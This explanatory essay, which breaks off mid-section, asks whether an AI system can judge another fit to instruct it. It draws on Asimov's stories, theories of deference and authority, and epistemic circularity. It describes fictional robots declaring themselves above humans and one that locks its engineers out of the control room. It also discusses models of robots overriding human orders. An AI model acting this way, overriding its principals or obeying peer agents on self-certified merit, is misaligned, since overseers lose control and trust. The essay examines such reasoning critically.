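# Can an AI system judge whether another AI system is fit to give it instructions?

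## Asimov's two robots and the question they raise

An AI system that acts on instructions needs a way to decide whose instructions to follow. Ordinary computers mostly rely on passwords and permissions for this. The decision is harder when a system can weigh an instruction and refuse it, and harder still when the sender is another AI system. The receiving system can then only use its own reasoning to assess the sender's. If the two reason in the same way, a favourable judgement may show only that they are alike.

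The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov explored a version of this problem in his 1974 short story "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him". When he reprinted it in *The Complete Robot*, he classed it as a story of robots as a menace, though one that strictly follows his Three Laws of Robotics. The Laws first appeared in full in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human beings, except where an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two. In "Runaround", a robot gets stuck between the Second and Third Laws because it has been ordered to a selenium pool that is dangerous to approach. In the 1974 story, the problem comes from the term "human being" in the Second Law.

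### Whose orders?

Keith Harriman, research director of the company that makes the robots, explains the difficulty to a new model called George Ten. For two centuries the company's robots have worked mostly in space, among experts who gave few foolish orders, and the damage stayed small. On Earth a robot would meet children, criminals and decent people who have no idea what their orders will lead to, and two people might give it opposite orders. Harriman worries more about the Second Law than the First because a robot may go twenty years without having to save anyone, but it takes orders all the time. When the First Law forces a choice between victims, the older robots decide only by the number of people. Their designers thought it impractical for a robot to weigh talent or usefulness to society, because it could take so long to decide that it would freeze.

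The company tries to build that kind of judgement into the George series. These robots weigh each person's age, sex, position, intelligence, maturity and sense of responsibility. The earliest models judged so slowly that they came to a standstill, and the next ones needed so many pathways that the brain became unwieldy. The latest begin by obeying everybody and learn to discriminate under supervision, much as a child does. Opponents of robots then object that a robot obeying A over B has marked B as the lesser person and violated B's rights. Harriman has no answer to this and gives the problem to George Ten.

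George Ten asks for help from George Nine, the robot built just before him, rather than from a human being, because anything a human says to him might carry some of the force of an order and bias his thinking. Once he has created a line of thought, the mere fact of having created it "commends it" to him and makes it hard to let go, whereas Nine would come to it fresh. Harriman remarks that Nine is very much like Ten, except for certain lacks.

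The advice that comes out of their first consultation looks harmless. The company should build tiny robotic birds and insects for pest control, too simple to need the Three Laws, and let the public get used to those. The government takes up the plan, and the company puts both Georges into storage. There, in whispers spread over a month, they return to the matter of orders. Ten asks, Nine answers, and the argument runs as follows:

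1. The Second Law requires obedience to human beings. To apply it when orders conflict, a robot must first define "human being".
2. Appearance cannot supply the definition, because two people who look alike may differ completely in intelligence, education, maturity and responsibility.
3. The term must therefore mean a person "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order and, where several people are involved, the fittest of them.
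4. Fitness of this kind has nothing to do with the shape of a body or with what it is made of.
5. Of all the reasoning individuals that each George has met, the other George is the fittest.
6. The Georges are therefore human beings within the meaning of the Laws, and they take priority over the rest.

In the exchange behind the fifth step, Ten tells Nine that he wanted company because of this question. He dares not judge it himself and needs someone "outside the circle of my own thoughts". Nine immediately names Ten. Ten objects that he is a robot, but Nine replies that his own need to disregard shape and form outranks the distinction between metal and flesh. Ten then names Nine in return. Neither robot nominates himself, but together they reach the conclusion that Ten had thought it improper to reach alone.

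The Georges read the First Law to mean that when some harm is unavoidable, the fittest should suffer the least of it. Their ranking of fitness therefore determines whom robots should protect first as well as whom they should obey, and ordinary human beings become "of lesser account" in both. The little robotic birds turn out to have been Ten's way of preparing for a society organized this way.

### Where the argument can fail

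One gap is logical. Nine is built to ignore shape and form when judging human beings, which rightly keeps him from preferring a tall man's order to a short man's. But he also uses this rule to decide who counts as human, which is a different question. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for computing professionals, treats the stories as thought experiments about a design and emphasises this weakness, since a designer can define "human" for a robot in any number of ways and its behaviour will follow the definition. He points to a later Asimov novel in which robots facing the same difficulty settle on all members of the species *Homo sapiens*, a definition that excludes any machine, however wise.

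Correcting the definition of a human being does not solve the problem, though. A robot could accept that it is not human and still ask which of the minds around it most deserves to be listened to. So the claim that the Georges are the fittest needs to be examined separately.

Part of the robots' judgment has outside support. Harriman tells Ten that he has stored more information about human beings than any human being could, which is good evidence of his knowledge. There is no such evidence about his character, and a human examiner might well rate him lower on it, since he has been steering the company's entire programme towards an end he has not disclosed to Harriman. Nine does not hold this against him, because Nine thinks the end is right. The range of candidates is also very narrow, since each robot compares the other only with the individuals he has met, and Ten has met few people outside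 the staff of one company. The two robots set the standard, decide what counts as meeting it and judge each other by it, and nobody else reviews their judgment.

Ten consults Nine to guard against one kind of error, a thinker's attachment to his own idea. Even a very similar reader can help with that, but is much less use against errors that come from a shared design. Ten seems not to notice the difference. Earlier in the story, Nine reaches the same dead end as Ten over simplifying the robot brain, and Ten concludes that the dead end isn't peculiar to his own thinking. But Nine comes from the same series and has been studying films that Ten chose for him. If two reasoners are each wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on the same question one time in a hundred. If they always go wrong together, that rises to one time in ten, and the second opinion adds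 nothing. Asimov has the two Georges sitting knee to knee "like an image and its reflection", but they probably fall somewhere between these cases.

It would be unfair to fault the robots merely for using their own reasoning, since every judge, human or not, has to do the same. Philosophers call it epistemic circularity when someone relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable, and nobody avoids it entirely. Ten may even be right about himself, but the whispered conversation is no evidence that he is. Two Georges with a shared flaw in their judgement could have had the same conversation, word for word, and been equally satisfied.

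Even if George Ten really is the best mind in the building, it does not follow that anyone owes him obedience. An off-duty airline captain travelling as a passenger may fly better than the captain on duty, but the crew still obeys the one on duty, because authority rests on an appointment that others recognise, not on competence. The original Second Law crudely respected this distinction by requiring robots to obey a child but not another machine, regardless of merit. Harriman's engineers wanted robots to be able to disregard the child's order, so they made merit the test instead of status. They seem not to have asked whether a robot might then qualify too.

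### A robot that asked nobody

Asimov had already written a blunter case in "Reason" (1941), in which the engineers Powell and Donovan supervise a space station that beams energy to the planets. QT-1, the robot that coordinates the station, has unusual powers of reasoning. It starts from the certainty that it exists because it thinks, and concludes that the stars and planets outside are not real and that its human instructors are short-lived, unimportant creatures. The station's other robots become its disciples and stop taking human orders. When a solar storm threatens to push the beam off target and burn inhabited land, QT-1 keeps the engineers out of the control room and holds the beam perfectly on target.

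Asimov published the story before he stated the Three Laws, but the engineers' eventual explanation anticipates them. As Clarke recounts it, the robot knows it can hold the beam steadier than the engineers can, so it has to keep them away from the controls.

QT-1 compares its instructors with itself, finds them inferior and stops listening, without consulting an equal. The Georges are careful, well informed about the world and anxious for a second opinion. Yet QT-1's claim to competence is easier to check. Its beliefs about the universe are absurd, but the engineers can find out whether the beam stays on target without sharing those beliefs. They have what researchers call ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the system under assessment. A steady beam is a reason to leave QT-1 in charge of the beam, but not of anything else. No instrument measures fitness by mind,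 character and knowledge, so the Georges have less evidence for their conclusion, even though they reason more carefully.

Asimov returned to the pattern in 1985, when he added a law protecting humanity as a whole and placed it above the other three. Clarke observes that Asimov's robots adopt this law, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can apply it, because they judge themselves more capable than anyone else of dealing with the problems.

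### The same question for language models

Stories can show what would have to be true for an argument to work, though they are not evidence about machines. Asimov's argument now has a practical counterpart.

A language model is a program that produces text. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program can predict well how a piece of writing continues, and further training shapes it to answer questions and carry out requests. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, usually with labels showing where each part came from.

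An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model writes a step, such as a web search or a command to run a program. The software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. One agent can direct others by splitting up a job, writing instructions for each part and collecting the results. An agent that receives these instructions is roughly in George Nine's position, since another machine wrote them. Developers also use language models as AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive. They give the model a piece of work, or two pieces to compare, and ask for a score or a preference.

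A model is a file, and its owner can run many copies of it at once. The agent that writes the instructions, the agent that carries them out and the judge that marks the result may all be the same model with different opening text, which makes their situation similar to that of the two Georges in their cubicle.

In this report, the judge is the system that assesses another system or itself. The instructor is the person or system whose instructions the judge may follow. A peer is another AI system of roughly the judge's own ability, and a copy is a peer that runs the same model. The general question is whether a judge can tell that an instructor is fit to instruct it, and how much somebody who does not already trust the judge should rely on its approval.

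A judge's approval is evidence that a candidate is fit only to the extent that the judge is less likely to approve unfit candidates. In an invented example, a judge approves 95 of every 100 fit candidates and 90 of every 100 unfit ones. An observer who thought a candidate had a 50% chance of being fit should raise that estimate to only about 51% after the judge approves it. If the judge approved just as many fit candidates but only 10 of every 100 unfit ones, the estimate should rise to about 90%.

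The question comes in three forms. In the simplest, a system judges itself, as QT-1 did. An agent does this whenever it has to decide whether its own view of a task is good enough to weigh against an instruction. It can miss a fault in its reasoning because it uses the same reasoning to check for faults.

A system may instead judge a copy of itself. The Georges are close to this position, though Nine has a simpler brain than Ten. A copy may have read different documents or approached the problem differently, so it can catch a slip or supply a missing fact. But the two have the same training, so a mistake that comes from that training will probably look equally reasonable to both.

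The candidate may instead be a different system, built by other people and trained in another way. Its agreement with the judge can then be informative, because it had a fair chance of disagreeing. But when the two disagree, the judge has only its own view to decide which is mistaken, and it may rate the candidate lower simply for reasoning differently. Two companies' models may also have learned from much of the same public text, so people have to measure how much their mistakes differ.

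## What would make an AI system fit to instruct another

Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent that orders its medicines. Another agent, which forecasts demand, instructs it to cancel tomorrow's delivery of an antibiotic. The ordering agent then has to judge whether the forecasting agent is fit to instruct it. The forecaster may be wrong about what the wards will use. It may be working for a rival supplier who would gain from the cancellation, rather than for the hospital's patients. And the hospital may not have given it any say over deliveries.

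These are questions about judgement, aims and authority, and an instructor is fit only if all three answers are good. George Ten's phrase about mind, character and knowledge covers judgement and aims but leaves out authority. The answers also rest on different evidence. Past forecasts can show sound judgement if the hospital recorded what the wards used. They show very little about aims, because an accurate forecaster can work for anyone, and they can't show that the system was appointed to give instructions.

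### Sound judgement

Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophical debate, distinguishes people publicly recognized as experts from people who are reliably right. Recognized experts are easy to identify, but some are misinformed or biased. Reliability is a much better reason to defer, but it's hard to assess, because checking someone's record requires ground truth, and anyone who already has that has less need of the expert. The hospital avoids this problem because it learns a day later what the wards used. If the instructor advises on whether to build a new wing, the hospital may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, or never find out.

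Even if the judge has formed some view of how the instructor's opinions relate to the facts, it still needs a standard for deciding when to hand decisions over. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes one. It argues that to defer to an expert, or to trust them totally, is to prefer, for every decision, to use the expert's opinions instead of one's own. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney.

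The simpler rule of adopting whatever probability the expert gives fails when the expert is unsure of its own expertise, as sensible experts often are. Suppose an expert estimates the probability that the wards will run short of the antibiotic. If they will run short, its estimate is 0.7. If they won't, its estimate is 0.4. A judge who knows this and hears 0.7 can be certain of a shortage, because the expert gives that estimate only when there will be one. Copying the 0.7 would throw that information away. The expert stops at 0.7 because it can't tell which of the two estimates is the right one to hold.

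Suppose a judge hasn't heard the figure and thinks *a* and *b* equally likely. Someone offers the judge an even-money bet of one unit on which is true. The table compares the expert just described with an anti-expert, whose opinions run against the facts. Both patterns come from Dorst and colleagues.

| Expert | What is true | Its probability for *a* | Its bet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound expert | *a* | 0.7 | on *a* | wins 1 |
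| Sound expert | *b* | 0.4 | on *b* | wins 1 |
| Anti-expert | *a* | 0.2 | on *b* | loses 1 |
| Anti-expert | *b* | 0.8 | on *a* | loses 1 |

A judge that bets for itself expects to break even. It always wins if it lets the sound expert bet and always loses if it lets the anti-expert bet, even though the anti-expert is the more confident of the two. The sound expert is never more than 70% sure of anything, while the anti-expert calculates an expected gain of 0.6 on each of its bets.

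At other odds the sound expert can lose as well. If offered a bet that pays 2 if *a* is true and costs 1 if *b* is true, it accepts even when *b* is true, because a probability of 0.4 for *a* is enough to make the bet look good. But the judge would have accepted the same bet, so it loses nothing by handing over the decision. In general, an expert who deserves total trust still makes mistakes, but the judge never expects to do better by keeping the decision.

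Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference about decisions is equivalent to a condition on estimates. Write J(X) for the judge's estimate of some quantity X and E(X) for the expert's. The judge totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

J(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

The upright bar means "given that". Under this condition, if the judge learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, its own estimate would be at least t too. Because X can be any quantity, including the negative of another one, the condition also covers low estimates. To apply it to the table, let X be 1 if *a* is true and 0 if it isn't, so that an estimate of X is a probability for *a*. Given that the sound expert's estimate is at least 0.7, *a* must be true, so the judge's estimate rises to 1, which meets the condition. Given that the anti-expert's estimate is at least 0.8, *b* must be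 true, so the judge's estimate drops to 0, which fails the condition.

It matters that X can be any quantity, not just the answer to a yes-or-no question. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possibilities in which the judge trusts the expert about every claim but would still be wrong to let the expert make its decisions. The expert always accepts a gamble that pays 29 under one possibility and loses 3 or 13 under the others, while the judge expects that gamble to lose 0.26. An exam of true-or-false questions could miss this kind of weakness.

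Total trust can also be described in terms of accuracy, which is probably closer to what most people mean by better judgement. A judge totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when it expects that estimate to be more accurate than its own on every reasonable way of scoring accuracy. Dorst and colleagues call a way of scoring reasonable if anyone would expect their own estimate to score better under it than any other particular number.

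A better result on one score is not enough to make an AI system fit to instruct another. In a single-claim version of an example credited to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, the judge gives the claim a probability of 0.2. The expert gives it 1 if it's true and 0.4 if it's false. The judge expects the expert to do better on squared error, a common score where lower is better, with an average of 0.128 against its own 0.16. But suppose the decision is whether to accept a bet that pays 7 if the claim is true and costs 3 if it's false. The expert always accepts, since even at 0.4 it expects to gain 1. The judge expects to lose 1 by following that policy, so it should make this decision itself. A model that tops a leaderboard built on one score could likewise be unfit to make some decisions for another system.

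The judge in Pettigrew's example knows beforehand that the expert will be more confident than it is, but hasn't raised its own confidence. If a judge can predict which way an instructor will disagree with it and still keeps its own opinion, it doesn't totally trust the instructor on that question.

Few experts deserve trust on every question. Dorst and colleagues point out that people listen to a meteorologist about rain, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The result about accuracy applies to one quantity at a time, so the ordering agent could totally trust the forecaster's estimate of antibiotic use and nothing else, much as QT-1's engineers could trust it with the beam. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that such limited trust still justifies handing over the decisions that depend on that question, but they don't fully prove it.

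### Acceptable aims

In all of these bets, Dorst and colleagues value each option by what it is worth to the person deferring, and the expert supplies only the probabilities. An ordering agent that totally trusts the forecaster adopts the forecaster's opinions about demand but still decides for itself how bad a shortage is compared with wasted stock.

Instructions rarely come as probabilities. A forecaster that reports a 30% chance of a shortage leaves the trade-off to the ordering agent, but one that tells the agent to cancel the delivery has already made it, using weights the agent can't see. An anti-expert on antibiotics and an excellent forecaster paid by a rival supplier might send the same bad instruction, and total trust guards only against the anti-expert. Worsnip makes a similar point about people. An economist may know which policies raise national income without being an expert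 on whether income matters more than equality.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study how a system should act when it has to infer someone's aims from their orders. In each round of their model, a person orders an action, and the robot she works with either takes that action or chooses another. Every action has numerical features, such as the time it takes and what it costs. The reward for an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person cares about that feature. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. Both receive the same reward, so the robot has no competing aims. The person can make mistakes, though in the main version of the model she gives good orders more often than bad ones.

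Milli and colleagues define two measures:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered.
- Autonomy advantage is the reward that the robot can expect to earn over and above what the ordered action would have earned.

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. If a robot disobeys one order in ten, and earns 8 that time when obeying would have earned 6, its obedience is 0.9 and its average advantage is 0.2. So a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

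The optimal robot in this model starts with beliefs about the weights and updates them after every order. It takes whichever action is best for the average of the weights it still considers possible. Its expected reward is never lower than that of a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational, meaning that she always orders the best action. If she never errs, every set of weights that fits her orders so far makes her latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she does err, the robot's estimate of her weights improves until it can recognise her mistakes, provided that its starting beliefs didn't rule out the true weights. In the long run it follows only the orders that are best. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains over a robot that always obeys, but it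 also learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

The case for letting a capable robot overrule people depends on the robot having the right list of features. Suppose a delivery robot's model contains only time and cost, and it can take a slow, expensive route, a fast, cheap one, or one halfway between them on both counts. Its owner orders the middle route because it avoids a school. No weights on time and cost alone can make that route the best outright, so a robot that acts on its estimate will treat her order as a mistake and won't take the route, however often she asks. The school example is invented, but Milli and colleagues give the arithmetic of a case with the same structure.

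In simulations, robots whose model of the person's preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have. Their autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that simply followed her orders. Robots whose model had superfluous features tended to obey too much, but still did better than the obedient robot. Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes did less harm, at least for a robot that picks the feature weights that make her past orders most likely. Such a robot would take the same actions whatever error rate it assumed.

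Milli and colleagues also suggest how a robot of this type could notice that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it records whether it would have picked the ordered action if that order were its only evidence. If its model has the right features, it should nearly always pick the ordered action. If the rate is clearly lower, the robot goes on obeying. This improved results in the simulation when features were missing. However, the test doesn't identify the missing features, and a person who often gave pointless orders would also produce a low rate.

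The theorem assumes a shared reward, and that assumption is no longer safe if another AI system replaces the person giving orders. "Rational" here only means good at pursuing whatever weights one has. A forecaster that works for a rival supplier can be perfectly rational, and an ordering agent that inferred the forecaster's weights exactly would serve the supplier very well. So the result supports obeying a perfect reasoner only once somebody has established that its aims are the right ones, which for the ordering agent presumably means aims that suit the hospital and its patients. But the ordering agent's model of what they want may also be missing features. If both agents learned the same incomplete model, each is likely to find the other's aims acceptable.

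### Authority by merit, role or consent

An instructor with sound judgement and good aims may still have no right to give orders. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz says the basic problem is how anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. In his view, the justification is a service that the authority provides to the people who obey it.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's conditions for authority. The main one, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis, is that someone normally has authority over people if they are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating that person's instructions as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A further condition is that acting well in the matter is more important than deciding for oneself.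 Raz accepts that meeting both conditions may not always be enough.

Placani illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. For a member who accepts the board's authority, the ban replaces the arguments for and against toys, because the board has already weighed them. Raz calls this pre-emption, and it covers only the reasons that the board was supposed to consider. If the forecaster had authority of this kind over stock levels, the ordering agent would have to stop recalculating demand after every instruction, but it could still refuse an instruction to break the law.

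The robots with missing features are a small mathematical example of Raz's thesis. They have a reason to earn the reward whether or not anyone gives them orders, and they earn more of it by obeying than by acting on their own estimates. When the robot's model is complete and the person is prone to error, the robot earns more by acting on its own estimates, so by Raz's main condition the person loses authority over it. Most owners would find that hard to accept, because they would expect to be able to stop their own robot even if it was usually right.

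That expectation rests on a different idea of authority. Hershovitz (2010), in *The Role of Authority*, argues that justifying the authority of people in roles such as chef, teacher and parent requires justifying the practices those roles belong to. He holds that being able to do an authority's job isn't enough to give someone authority. On this view the off-duty airline captain has no claim to the crew's obedience, however well she flies. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. Authority may also come from consent. Two companies that agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling have a reason to comply even if a better arbitrator was available.

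The Georges' conclusion depends on Raz's kind of authority, the only kind in which having the best mind available can give anyone a claim to obedience. But Raz's test applies to particular people and particular matters, so it doesn't produce the single ranking of everybody that the Georges need before they can put themselves at the top. Ten might pass the test for instructing Nine on robot design, but fail it for instructing a grown woman on whom to marry, because making her own choice may matter more than making the best one.

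If authority comes from a role or from consent, their argument fails much sooner. The company never appointed either robot to direct anyone, and no human had agreed to rank below them. The Georges did accept each other, but their consent couldn't bind anyone else, just as two employees can't free themselves from their employer by agreeing to take orders from each other.

The station robots in "Reason" obey QT-1, which gives it a kind of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most political philosophers distinguish de facto authority, which is roughly the fact that others obey, from authority that involves a right to direct them. A group of AI agents could easily end up with a de facto leader just because one of them writes instructions and the others tend to follow whatever they receive.

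A role authorises its holder to give instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the instructions are good, since an organisation can appoint someone incompetent or dishonest. Its advantage is that others can check it without assessing the holder's competence or honesty. The hospital's records, for example, show whether the forecaster is in charge of deliveries. Developers' rules about whom a model should obey also rely mostly on roles.

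### Where the judge's estimate comes from

Raz also holds that nobody can have authority unless the people subject to it are able to know that it meets his conditions. They need a reliable belief that it does, because otherwise their obedience would be "haphazard". Placani doubts that his account can give them grounds for that belief. She argues that if someone would do better by treating certain instructions as binding, that is a reason to act as if their source were legitimate, but not yet a reason to believe that it is. A reason to act might be enough for the ordering agent, since its immediate problem is what to do about the delivery. But it would still need grounds for thinking that it would do better by obeying.

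Those grounds have to come from the agent's own reasoning. Even an appointment needs some interpretation, because the agent has to decide whether the record is genuine and whether it covers this delivery. Judging aims takes more interpretation, since the robot in Milli and colleagues' model can't give weight to a feature it doesn't have. Total trust also depends on the judge's own reasoning. The J in the formula stands for the judge's estimates, including its estimate of how the expert's opinions relate to the facts, and the condition doesn't require those estimates to be right.

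A judge that has mixed up the two experts in the table fully satisfies the condition. It believes the forecaster follows the pattern of 0.7 and 0.4, so it hands over every even-money bet and expects to win one unit each time. The forecaster actually follows the pattern of 0.2 and 0.8, so the judge loses one unit each time. It will discover the mistake within a few bets if it can see the results, but otherwise it will keep losing while expecting to win.

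## Why a reasoner's own standard cannot certify its reasoning

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. Benjamin Jowett, Standard Ebooks), Socrates argues against the idea that a judge could learn to tell sound experts from anti-experts by becoming good at assessing experts in general. He is responding to Critias, who defines wisdom as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself that is separate from medicine, building or any other subject.

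Socrates grants that such a science might exist and asks what anyone could do with it. People learn about health from medicine and how to build from building. Someone with only knowledge of knowledge could tell that a man knows something, but not what he knows. Testing a stranger who claims to be a doctor means asking him about health and disease and checking whether his answers are true and his treatments right. Only someone who knows medicine can do that, so the wise man can't tell a doctor from an impostor. Like any other craftsman, Socrates says, he "will only know his fellow in art or wisdom". George Nine is in much the same position. He can recognise a mind that reasons about orders as he does, but that doesn't mean he can recognise one that reasons about them correctly.

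This goes too far as a claim about all judges. People without medical training do choose between doctors, partly by noticing whose patients recover, which is a kind of evidence Socrates leaves out. He concedes that knowledge of knowledge would help someone who already knows a subject test others on it. He also doubts that a perfect test of competence would be enough. People in a city where no impostor ever passed as a pilot, a doctor or a general might still live badly if nobody knew good from evil, because sound judgement does not guarantee acceptable aims.

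### The criterion and the circle

The ancient Greek sceptics known as Pyrrhonists had a more general version of the problem. People disagree about almost everything, and to settle a disagreement they need a criterion, some way of telling true beliefs from false ones. But they disagree about criteria too, and to choose between those they would already have to know which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* restates this problem of the criterion as two claims about any source of belief, K:

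1. To know that any belief from K is true, a person must already know that K is reliable.
2. To know that K is reliable, a person must already know that some of the beliefs it has produced are true.

Each piece of knowledge requires the other first, so nobody can have either. Checking K against a second source only postpones the problem, because the same two claims apply to that source and nobody has an endless supply of sources.

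William Alston, the philosopher who introduced the term epistemic circularity, thought that the first claim demands too much. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) uses sense perception as its main example. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the window, and I check by looking for myself. I could use a camera instead, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. If I collect many such checks and 97% of the beliefs turn out true, I seem to have good evidence that perception is reliable. But I could accept my premises only because I was already relying on perception in practice. This is less crude than arguing "p, therefore p", because the conclusion that perception is reliable isn't one of the premises.

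Alston calls a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that same source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. Reasoning is almost certainly basic for an AI judge, because even with a record of its past verdicts and an answer key, it has to reason about whether the two match.

Alston argues that a circular argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. A person may have good grounds for believing there is a goldfinch simply because she sees one and has no reason for doubt. In that case, she has good grounds for each premise before she has shown anything about perception in general, and the premises support the conclusion in the usual way. Alston replies that requiring her to justify the reliability of her eyesight first would lead to an endless series of demands. If seeing the bird isn't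 enough without a justified belief that seeing is reliable, then the two together need another justified belief to support them, and so on.

Alston admits two limits. The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because that person won't accept the premises. And nobody can justify every premise by argument, since the attempt soon requires using the conclusion, that perception is reliable, as a premise. Alston compares justifying a belief to tying it down with a rope. We can tie down any one belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down every rope we use.

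In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston added that a crystal-ball gazer can use the same defence. If crystal balls are reliable, the gazer can show this by using a crystal ball to check their track record. So the argument doesn't help anyone tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, which is what an observer needs to do with an AI judge. A judge with sound reasoning may well have good grounds for trusting itself, but one with unsound reasoning can offer the same argument, and the observer can't use that argument to tell the two apart.

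### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave an example that makes the fault easier to see. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads the story over ten days and removes her other sources of information. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently. Her reasoning goes like this:

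1. On the first day the gauge reads "full".
2. She trusts it, so she believes that the tank is full.
3. The reading matches what she believes about the tank, so she concludes that the gauge was right.
4. She does the same on each of the next nine days, whatever the gauge reads.
5. She concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and is therefore reliable.

Vogel calls this bootstrapping. Most philosophers who discuss it agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but they have trouble saying which step is wrong. If she may believe the gauge's fuel readings, the third step follows by simple logic. The ten-day record just adds up the daily results, and generalising from a good record is ordinary induction.

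Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes a man who tests his colour vision. A helper holds up coloured cards, and each time a card looks red, the man concludes that it is red and that his eyes worked. Cohen points out that the man knew before the first card that every trial would count as a success.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, defines a "no-lose investigation" as one that might support a conclusion but that the investigator knows in advance can't count against it. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has had them and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so they shouldn't convince him. An AI judge that asks itself for reasons to support its verdict is in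 the same position if it can argue for a wrong verdict as fluently as for a right one.

Roxanne's method produces ten matches out of ten whether her gauge is good or broken, so it should not change her confidence in the gauge. Titelbaum mentions a dipstick as the sort of independent check she needs. Suppose a good gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, while a broken one, which points at random to one of four levels, agrees 25% of the time. If Roxanne starts out 50% confident that her gauge is good, three agreements in a row would raise her confidence to about 98%.

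A dipstick can check a gauge because a fault in the gauge doesn't affect the dipstick. It would be useless as a check if its maker had marked the levels by reading the gauge, however different the two looked. Similarly, a second AI judge trained on the first judge's verdicts may repeat the first judge's mistakes.

Barnett also describes a more direct mistake. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes him. But a knave would also say yes, as would half the fools. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the stranger is a knight only from 33% to 40%, and the chance that he is a knave rises equally. Raymond would learn much more by asking five yes-or-no questions whose answers he already knows.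 A knave would get the first one wrong, and a fool would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

Bootstrapping is sometimes informative. Cohen grants that the colour test could have gone badly, for instance if the cards had seemed to keep changing colour, so a clean run is some evidence that the man's colour vision is reliable. But if red things always look green to him, he will notice nothing odd. Likewise, asking an AI judge the same question several times may expose answers that vary, but it will not expose a mistake the judge makes every time.

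### Where a reasoner has to start

Barnett thinks that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she trusts the gauge's fuel reading. He holds that nobody should trust a source about anything, including its own reliability, without prior reason to think it reliable. This explains the gauge case well. But when applied to a person's own reasoning, it comes very close to the first of the sceptics' two claims, and Barnett himself draws some pessimistic lessons for beliefs about one's own faculties.

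Vogel proposes forbidding the use of a rule of reasoning to support its own reliability. He wants this ban to stop Roxanne only at the last step, where she infers general reliability from a perfect record. Cohen objects that if a rule can establish its own perfect record, it's hard to see why it can't also establish its reliability. He adds that the ban, as worded, already stops the man with the cards from concluding that the first card is red. Titelbaum reports that the philosopher James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to block bootstrapping will be open to scepticism.

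A different reply accepts that every reasoner must start from unproved trust in itself. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid said that trying to prove reason reliable by reasoning was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he was honest. He took the reliability of our faculties as a first principle that needs no proof. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges, which must stay put if the door is to turn. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to them without evidence, because someone who took nothing for granted could never begin an inquiry. Alston argues on practical grounds that we can't examine any question without some way of forming beliefs, and that a replacement for our present ways would be no better supported.

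The usual objection is that none of this makes the starting assumptions true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sceptic can agree that it's sensible to keep using our faculties and still deny that we have grounds for the beliefs they produce. Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that Alston's appeal to practical rationality fails as an attempt to assess our sources of belief from outside.

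The objection is fair, but the reply still seems right about a reasoner's own reasoning, because a reasoner has nothing else to start from. The reply doesn't excuse Roxanne, because she could buy a dipstick. An AI agent has to use its own reasoning to decide what to do, but it can easily decline to follow an instructor. The agent's need to trust itself is also not a reason for anyone else to trust it.

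### From trusting oneself to trusting a copy

Some philosophers think that self-trust does extend to others. The philosopher Richard Foley argued in 2001 that people rely on their own faculties without being able to prove them reliable, and that other people's faculties are broadly similar. Much of what anyone believes also came from other people. Someone who trusts herself but gives their opinions no weight is therefore inconsistent, because she treats like cases differently. In Foley's version, another person's opinion gives her some reason to share it, but that reason normally lapses if she already has a conflicting opinion.

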